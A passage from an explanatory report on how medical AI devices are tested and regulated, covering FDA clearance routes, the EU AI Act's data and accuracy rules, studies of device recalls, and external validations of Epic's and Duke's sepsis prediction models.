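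Such a file could provide evidence that Zarzecki and colleagues consider more reliable than statistical detection. But only the FDA would see it, so hospitals and outside researchers would learn nothing from it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose the information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty", a phrase quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), if manufacturers did more monitoring after release. Innolitics supports this trade, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also save Innolitics' clients money before their products earn revenue. However, some failures would first be discovered in the care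 of real patients.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals argue that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That argument is weaker when a manufacturer buys its foundation model from another company and has not seen the training data either.

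Business groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device operates and the consequences of its errors, but warns that a poorly designed framework could discourage investment and keep useful products from patients. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring. She thinks sellers should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience they do not always do so.

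### Whether the FDA has cleared such a device

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has cleared a device that uses a language model. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the agency had cleared what it calls the first medical software with language models that patients talk to. Yet after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI.

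Both statements may be true in a sense. UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan their doctor sets. A language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database dates the clearance to December 2025 and classes the app as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The FDA may therefore count the app as a calculator with a conversational interface, although the spokesperson did not say so.

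The FDA summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". It describes software tests and a usability study with patients and clinicians, but gives no error rate for the conversation. If a patient said that their blood sugar was 115 and the app recorded 150, the algorithm would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The summary also does not specify which accents and ways of speaking the company included in its tests.

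## What medical and EU rules ask of test data, and what the public record shows

UpDoc's insulin app reached the US market without a clinical study, as US law allows. It took the 510(k) route, which required its maker to show that the app was "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.

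Nearly all medical AI in the United States takes the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, the route for low- or moderate-risk products with no predicate. Only two had gone through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

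The maker of the hypothetical X-ray software would choose an existing triage product as its predicate and show that its software performs about as well. If the older product was also tested only on images from fixed machines, the comparison could leave out portable images. An FDA reviewer could ask for them, but the predicate would give the reviewer no reason to do so. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates in this way. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

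### The FDA's guidance on test data

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises them, including that datasets should represent the intended patient population, that training and test sets should be independent, and that testing should take place in relevant conditions. The principles are final but not binding.

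Independence prevents a maker from testing a model on its training cases, but it doesn't make the test cases resemble the ones the model will be used on. The X-ray company could train and test on entirely different patients and still draw both sets from the same two hospitals, with no portable images in either. Zech's pneumonia network scored much higher on pooled held-out patients from its two training hospitals than on patients in Indiana, although both test sets were independent of the training data.

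The FDA has also written longer guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design to monitoring. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA asks makers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for drift after release. The guidance was issued as a draft, which Hogan Lovells does not mention, and an FDA planning list still has it among the guidances to finalise. In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), published in February, the law firm Covington told companies hoping for a comprehensive AI policy to keep waiting. The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has less standing than draft guidance.

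Since August 2025, the FDA has had final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a maker describes in advance how it will modify a device and assess each modification. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, so the choice of test cases in the plan matters for years. Because of underspecification, a plan that repeats only the standard test could fail to detect that a new version is worse.

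### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about data. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness, and generally AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law.

In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 10 requires training, validation and test datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the maker intends the system to be used. Makers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, according to the copy published by activeMind.legal. For systems that do not learn from data, the same quality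 criteria apply only to the test set.

A company that sells X-ray software to clinics that use many portable machines would have trouble showing that data with only five portable images in 1,000 meet these requirements. But the maker defines the software's intended purpose and can narrow it. If the instructions restrict the software to fixed machines, the data no longer need to include portable images. Such a restriction can be responsible, as it was when the aorta product excluded endografts, but hospitals then have to enforce it.

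A less obvious weakness is that Article 10 lets a maker meet the criteria with several datasets combined, even if none meets them alone. A maker could sensibly use this clause to pool test sets from several hospitals, none of which is representative by itself. On a looser reading, portable images in the training data could make up for their absence from the test data. The model might handle those images well, but nobody would have measured its errors on them.

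Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's life. The Act's recitals, which help to interpret it, add that the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the state of the art. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* also includes the recommendation that makers declare the expected performance in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A change from fixed to portable machines could be such a disruption. But makers have no official test to run. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Commission must "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods.

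An auditor who wants error rates by ethnicity needs to know each person's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. A new Article 4a lets makers and users of AI process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people in the dataset, but an auditor who wants to repeat the test on a retrained model may have to collect the data again.

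### Later dates and unfinished standards

Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed both through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2027:** the Commission's deadline for specifying where product law already gives equal protection, so that makers of products such as medical devices can skip the matching parts of the AI Act, possibly including Articles 10 and 15.
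- **2 December 2027:** Articles 10 and 15 start to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** they start to apply to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market earlier.

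Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a type and model, not just those already sold. If the X-ray company sells one copy in the EU before August 2028, it can sell the same design to a new clinic in 2031 without meeting Article 10. How long a system stays exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

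The EU gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. A maker that follows a "harmonised standard", which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Any figure for "sufficiently representative" would probably come from such a standard or from Commission guidelines. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described both as still in development.

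The law may change again for medical devices before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

The Omnibus also lets makers of AI medical devices use the Act's procedure for testing a product in real-world conditions before selling it. They can do this alone or with a future user such as a hospital. A maker that ran such a test at the clinic would get cases from the deployment distribution.

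### Requirements without numbers

None of the central terms in the US or EU texts comes with a numerical threshold.

| Term | Where it appears | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantially equivalent" | US 510(k) route | How far performance may fall below the predicate's, and on which cases | FDA reviewers |
| Representative of the intended patient population | Good Machine Learning Practice | How many patients of each kind the data should include | The maker, then FDA reviewers |
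| "Sufficiently representative" | AI Act, Article 10 | How closely the mix of cases must match the mix in use | The maker, then a notified body for most high-risk medical devices |
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" | AI Act, Article 15 | The lowest acceptable sensitivity, specificity or other measure | The same |

Makers of hiring and lending software will mostly assess their own products, because biometrics is the only use listed in the Act that outside assessors handle. National authorities can still investigate a product after it goes on sale.

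A good argument for leaving numbers out of the law is that the right target depends on how much harm an error does and how rare the cases are. By the rule of three, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, five times as many as for 5%. A figure strict enough for a collapsed lung might be impossible to reach for a disease with 200 known patients. But without numbers, two assessors can disagree about the same dataset. The EU acknowledges this risk in the Omnibus, which calls for timely guidance to reduce "divergent interpretation" across member states.

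Abulibdeh and colleagues would require retrospective tests on diverse data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and trials of at least 2,000 people afterwards. They defend the figure of 500 partly by noting that most existing trials fall short of it, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. Sample size is also a poor measure of coverage, since a random sample of 500 X-rays from the city hospitals would contain only two or three portable images.

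### What the public summaries report

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it clears. Windecker and colleagues searched these summaries for clinical performance studies, meaning tests of how well a device performs on patients or their data. They could not do the same for Europe, which had no public list of AI medical devices.

| Reported in the FDA's public documents | Devices | Share |
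|---|---|---|
| **All 903 devices** | | |
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% |
| An explicit statement that there was none | 218 | 24% |
| No information either way | 180 | 20% |
| **The 505 devices with a study** | | |
| Retrospective design | 193 | 38% |
| Prospective design without randomisation | 41 | 8% |
| Randomised design | 12 | 2% |
| Design not stated | 259 | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36% |
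| Information on sex subgroups | 145 | 29% |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 | 23% |

For about half of the devices with a study, the FDA's documents did not state whether the maker had tested on old records or on new patients. For almost two-thirds, they did not report sensitivity. The reported results were usually good, with most scores above 0.80, but a few devices combined a high AUROC with very low sensitivity or specificity.

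Sex and age are also the easiest subgroups to report, since nearly every medical record includes them. The failures described earlier depended on the X-ray machine, a chest drain or the CT scan voltage. Windecker and colleagues did not count how many makers reported results by such features.

Salih and colleagues downloaded 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. Under "universality", they counted any validation across several institutions, patient groups or devices, or on external data, and found it in 174 summaries. "Robustness", which covers stress tests, repeatability and varied imaging conditions, appeared in 299, and "fairness", mostly results by subgroup, in 130.

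The paper's percentages overstate these results. Salih and colleagues set aside 586 of the 1,105 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them, then calculated the percentages from the remaining 519. Across all 1,105, universality appears in 16% of summaries rather than 33.5%, robustness in 27% rather than 57.6%, and fairness in 12% rather than 25%.

These lower figures could be undercounts. The researchers first screened the summaries by computer for words such as "robustness", "generalisability" and "bias". A maker that wrote "we tested on scans from nine hospitals" would have used none of the search terms. The researchers also hand-checked the summaries that contained none of the terms, but they do not say how many they recovered that way.

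Reporting on subgroups has improved. The share of the 519 summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on universality reached 45.5% in 2024 and then dropped sharply. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the six principles hardly changed from year to year.

### Trials with patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a more demanding test by checking whether each device had been studied in a registered clinical trial. They could link 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 to such a trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured accuracy or a similar stand-in, and three measured effects on workflow. They found three trials for the 1,059 radiology devices.

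The 34 trials would reveal little about rare kinds of cases. Twenty-five enrolled 500 people or fewer, 23 took place only in the United States, and only nine reported results by subgroup. Nearly all excluded children, and many cardiology trials excluded pregnant women. The researchers call the trials prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

The paper's title is stronger than its method supports. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries, which makers write at clearance, so trials that began later could easily be missing. An automated search of published papers may have caught some of these. The researchers did not look systematically for unregistered studies, and some summaries were not available in full. The study therefore shows only that this search found outcome trials for three devices.

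An outcome trial also measures something different from a test on unfamiliar cases. A randomised trial at one hospital can show that patients there do better with the software, but not whether patients would at a hospital with other scanners. Testing the software on old scans from 20 hospitals might be more informative about that, and would cost far less.

### What regulators see and the public does not

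All three research teams acknowledge that the FDA may have received evidence that it did not publish, so a maker may have done a subgroup analysis that is missing from the public summary. The study by Rao and colleagues, for example, included results by source and tube voltage, which makers need not put in a public summary. A regulator can also see less than the maker does, as when these researchers left the poor results on endografts out of their application.

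Confidential evidence may reassure a regulator, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether its own patients resemble those in the test data. Abulibdeh and colleagues call this a transparency gap and distinguish it from any weakness in the FDA's review.

Defenders of the current system can also argue that many tools do not need a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues cite software that generates work lists and links scans in an archive. For a program that measures the width of an artery, an accuracy study may be enough, because doctors already know how to use the measurement. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all 1,357 devices by risk or by how independently they operate, so their total includes products for which nobody would expect a trial on deaths or readmissions.

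This is a fair objection to requiring outcome trials. It is less persuasive as a defence of summaries that give little detail, because an accuracy study supports a product only on the kinds of cases it covered, and readers often cannot tell which those were. It can also be hard to say which tools are low-risk. A triage program makes no diagnosis, but if it misses a collapsed lung on a portable image, the patient may wait longer than without the software.

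The public record could shrink. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had been considering exempting several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Exempt products need no submission, so they would have no public summary. Other proposals would expand oversight, and Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

### Two studies of recalls

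If weak testing leads to failures, devices with weaker evidence should have more recalls. Two studies looked for this pattern in overlapping sets of devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a clear link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, found a weaker, uncertain link.

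| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| What the model predicts | Whether a device had any recall | How soon after authorisation a recall came |
| Comparison | No reported validation against some | Missing information on a study against a reported study |
| Other factors in the model | Type of company, year of clearance, specialty | Hardware, problems reported after sale, specialty and many others |
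| Result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

An odds ratio compares the odds that a recall ever happens, and a hazard ratio compares the rates at which recalls happen over time. For both, a ratio of 1 means no difference. When recalls are this rare, the two measures tend to be similar, so the choice between them explains little of the gap.

The two studies' underlying counts are largely consistent. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those explicitly stated to have none, and 7.2% of those with no information. Comparing the last two groups combined with the first, roughly as Lee and colleagues did, gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1. Most of the difference between the studies' results therefore seems to come from later steps in Ren and colleagues' analysis.

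First, they accounted for hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. A maker can recall a scanner with built-in AI for an electrical fault unrelated to its test data. If makers of products with hardware also report fewer clinical studies, missing studies will appear to cause recalls that the hardware caused. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty but not for hardware.

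Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the problems that users and makers had reported after sale. This is harder to justify if the aim is to measure the full effect of weak testing. Poor validation may lead to wrong results in use, then to reports of problems, and then to a recall. Adjusting for those reports would then remove part of the effect.

Ren and colleagues' statistical method pulls the estimates in the same direction. With 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate factors, an ordinary model would pick up many chance patterns, so they used one that shrinks each factor's estimate towards "no effect" unless the data strongly support an effect. This also shrinks real but moderate effects. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing.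 The intervals around these estimates overlap almost entirely.

Even so, Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls. They counted an association as evidence if it had at least an 80% probability of being above 1 under their model, which is much looser than the usual 95%. The fairest reading of the two studies is that devices without public evidence have had more recalls, but nobody yet knows how much of this is due to the lack of testing.

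In Lee's study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The odds ratio for public ownership was 5.9, larger than the one for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suspect that investor pressure leads to hasty launches. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to process recalls, so a high count may partly reflect better detection and handling of faults. Ren and colleagues did not include company type in their model.

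### Why recalls are a poor count of out-of-distribution errors

Under US law, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. Being wrong on an unusual case is not in itself a violation. Software with a stated sensitivity of 81% will miss 19 of every 100 patients with the disease, and doctors cannot easily tell whether a given miss is one of these expected misses or a sign that the software cannot read images from their machine.

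At the hypothetical clinic, a radiologist still reads every X-ray eventually. If the software misses a collapsed lung on a portable image, the radiologist finds it late and moves on to the next image. A recall could begin only after someone collected the misses, noticed that most came from portable machines, and reported the pattern.

Recall records seldom show whether unfamiliar cases were the cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by their recorded root cause. The most common categories were "software design" (68 recalls) and "under investigation by firm" (37). None of the categories covers unrepresentative training or test data. "Software design" could mean a program that crashes, one that swaps two patients' results or a model that fails on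 portable images.

Lee and colleagues grouped recalls by their effects instead, and 109 of the 182 recall events involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Some of these may have been out-of-distribution failures, but this category would also include a wrong unit conversion. They also found that 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that better testing before release could have caught some of the faults, though the tests would not necessarily have needed a wider range of cases.

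Ren and colleagues found that "usage" problems were among those most strongly linked to recalls. They suggest that these may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those of its original tests. That is plausible, but the category covers any failure to use a device as its maker expected, including simple mistakes by staff. Chen and colleagues found only two recalls with "use error" as the recorded cause.

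Recall counts also have no useful denominator. One recall may cover a single scanner or hundreds of thousands of units, and the FDA's records do not show how many patients each device assessed or how many belonged to a given subgroup. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies released without calling them recalls, so if a maker retrained its model on portable images in such an update, the change would not appear in these data.

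## Independent tests of medical AI in hospitals

A hospital's own records show how many patients a device assessed, which recall records do not. A hospital can run a product on its past or current patients, compare the output with what happened to those patients, and calculate an error rate for the mix of patients it treats. Researchers have done this most often for an alarm that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States.

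### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

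The first widely noticed outside test was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), where 0.5 is no better than chance.

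At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About one in eight of these alerts was correct. The model caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%, compared with about 18% if the same number of stays had been picked at random.

Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843 patients. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it flagged 38 hospital stays for each patient whom the alert might have helped. Epic interpreted the same number in the model's favour, saying in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

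Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The cut-off they used, 6, was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and the choice of cut-off does not affect the AUROC. The point about tuning is stronger, and Epic later built local tuning into the product.

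### Who counts as having sepsis, and from when

No single laboratory test confirms sepsis, so anyone who evaluates a sepsis model has to choose a definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures mostly to that choice, as Malcom reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health system. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team counted patients who met the US government's surveillance criteria, or who had a diagnosis code along with abnormal vital signs or blood counts and evidence of a failing organ. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

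A definition of sepsis determines which patients are positive cases. It also determines when each case begins, and therefore which of the model's scores count as predictions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, isolated the effect of timing. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, kept the model, the patients and the list of sepsis cases the same, and changed only the point after which they ignored the model's scores.

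| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent performance came from evidence in the record that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Similarly, the radiology models in Shahid and Iqbal's experiment recovered diagnoses from finished reports.

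The 0.47 probably overstates the model's weakness. Doctors had entered far fewer orders by that early point, so the model had less information. Kamran and colleagues also rated each stay by its highest score, and patients who never triggered a sepsis order had until discharge to reach a high one. But hospitals buy the alarm to find patients their doctors have not yet noticed, so the last row is the relevant test.

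The result also depends on which patients count as having sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's newer model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts under three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports (2,366 cases). They also cite a study of the original model that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That study took place at another hospital, so the codes may not be the only reason for the high score.

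Even the better clinical definitions of sepsis have two flaws when used to score a model. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as healthy. An alert for that patient would count as a false alarm, although it would be the most valuable kind. The definition may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In Dutta's study, the median warning was 3.4 hours. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the cases differ, but an alert can precede the defined onset and still come too late to help.

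### Sicker patients, lower scores

The model's AUROC also varied between hospitals when researchers used the same method at every hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at two hospitals with rates of 4% to 5%.

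AUROC was likely lower at hospitals with higher sepsis rates because their other patients were also very ill. A fast pulse and failing kidneys distinguish a patient with sepsis from someone recovering from a minor operation, but not from a cancer patient with other complications. The higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower AUROC, as the discussion of label shift explained. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

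*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined external tests of Epic's prediction tools from 22 studies, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
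| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration score's results matched its maker's figure almost exactly, so such figures can be a fair guide. The pooled sepsis figure has less support than the table implies. Nine of its 11 sites come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two entries are from Michigan and cover overlapping dates, so some hospital stays probably count twice. The three pooled studies do not include the one that found 0.83. Above all, an average of 0.65 is a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital when the sites range from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to validate the tools locally. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that it already advises customers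 to validate locally, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

The alarm may still have been useful despite its poor discrimination. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

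### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method and the Sepsis-3 definition, and it adjusts to each hospital by training on its past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model. More than 100 organisations still used the original, so the older results still apply to a product in use.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, immediately after each had switched to it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, run silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site.

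| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

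The cut-offs matter more to a hospital than the AUROC. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, even though the product has the same name and maker in both places.

The last row reflects a known limit of the product. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how good the usable scores are, but the excluded patients had sepsis and the model gave no reliable warning. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

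The new test also included many patients who were easy to classify. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the main task is to distinguish the very sick from the less sick. The 2021 study covered only hospital stays, so some of the difference between its AUROC of 0.63 and the new version's 0.82 to 0.92 comes from the different mix of patients. It is fairer to compare the new version with the old version on the same patients.

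Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model while doctors were seeing its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so it can contribute to the diagnosis it predicts. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for more than five months without showing anyone its scores. They found that its AUROC barely changed when they excluded scores from after the first antibiotic or culture order, though it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The second version thus appears to depend much less than the first on doctors' actions.

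False alarms remain common. If staff responded to every score above the cut-off, they would check 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions, but most of the remaining alerts would be false.

### Duke's model in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University in North Carolina, appears to have kept its accuracy elsewhere without retraining. Duke trained it on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

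The researchers credit Duke's diverse training data, in which about 30% of patients were Black. Other features of the test probably helped too. The Ohio team used an existing definition of sepsis based on vital signs, blood tests and a culture order, rather than billing codes. They also tested the model only on emergency patients, during the first 36 hours. The second version of Epic's model likewise did best at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The test doesn't show whether Duke's model would do as well on cancer wards, where an equally good result would be more surprising.

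*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint, gives the model's original AUROC at Duke as 0.882 on one test set, 0.943 on a later one, and 0.83 elsewhere in the text, so it is hard to tell whether the model lost any accuracy in Ohio. Most of the authors work at Duke, so the Ohio test was external but not fully independent.

The model had its highest AUROC at a standalone department in the town of Green. But when the researchers set each site's cut-off so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught only 27% of cases at Green, the lowest share at any site, compared with 76% at the largest department. Label shift could explain this if sepsis was rarer at Green. The model still ranked patients well there, but requiring one in five alerts to be correct would have made it far less useful.

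The preprint also gives two conflicting figures for workload in the largest department, 7 and 29 alerts a day, both at a precision of about 20%. That department had about 166 visits a day. If 3.4% of its patients had sepsis, as in the whole study, catching three-quarters of them at that precision would take about 21 alerts a day, so the higher figure is more plausible. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial before any hospital chooses a cut-off.

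### Radiology: a small typical drop and a few large ones

Most medical AI products read images, and the average loss of accuracy at a new hospital looks modest. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen et al., 2025) reviewed studies of CT and MRI models that reported both internal and external test results. AUROC fell by a median of about 0.03 from the internal to the external test.

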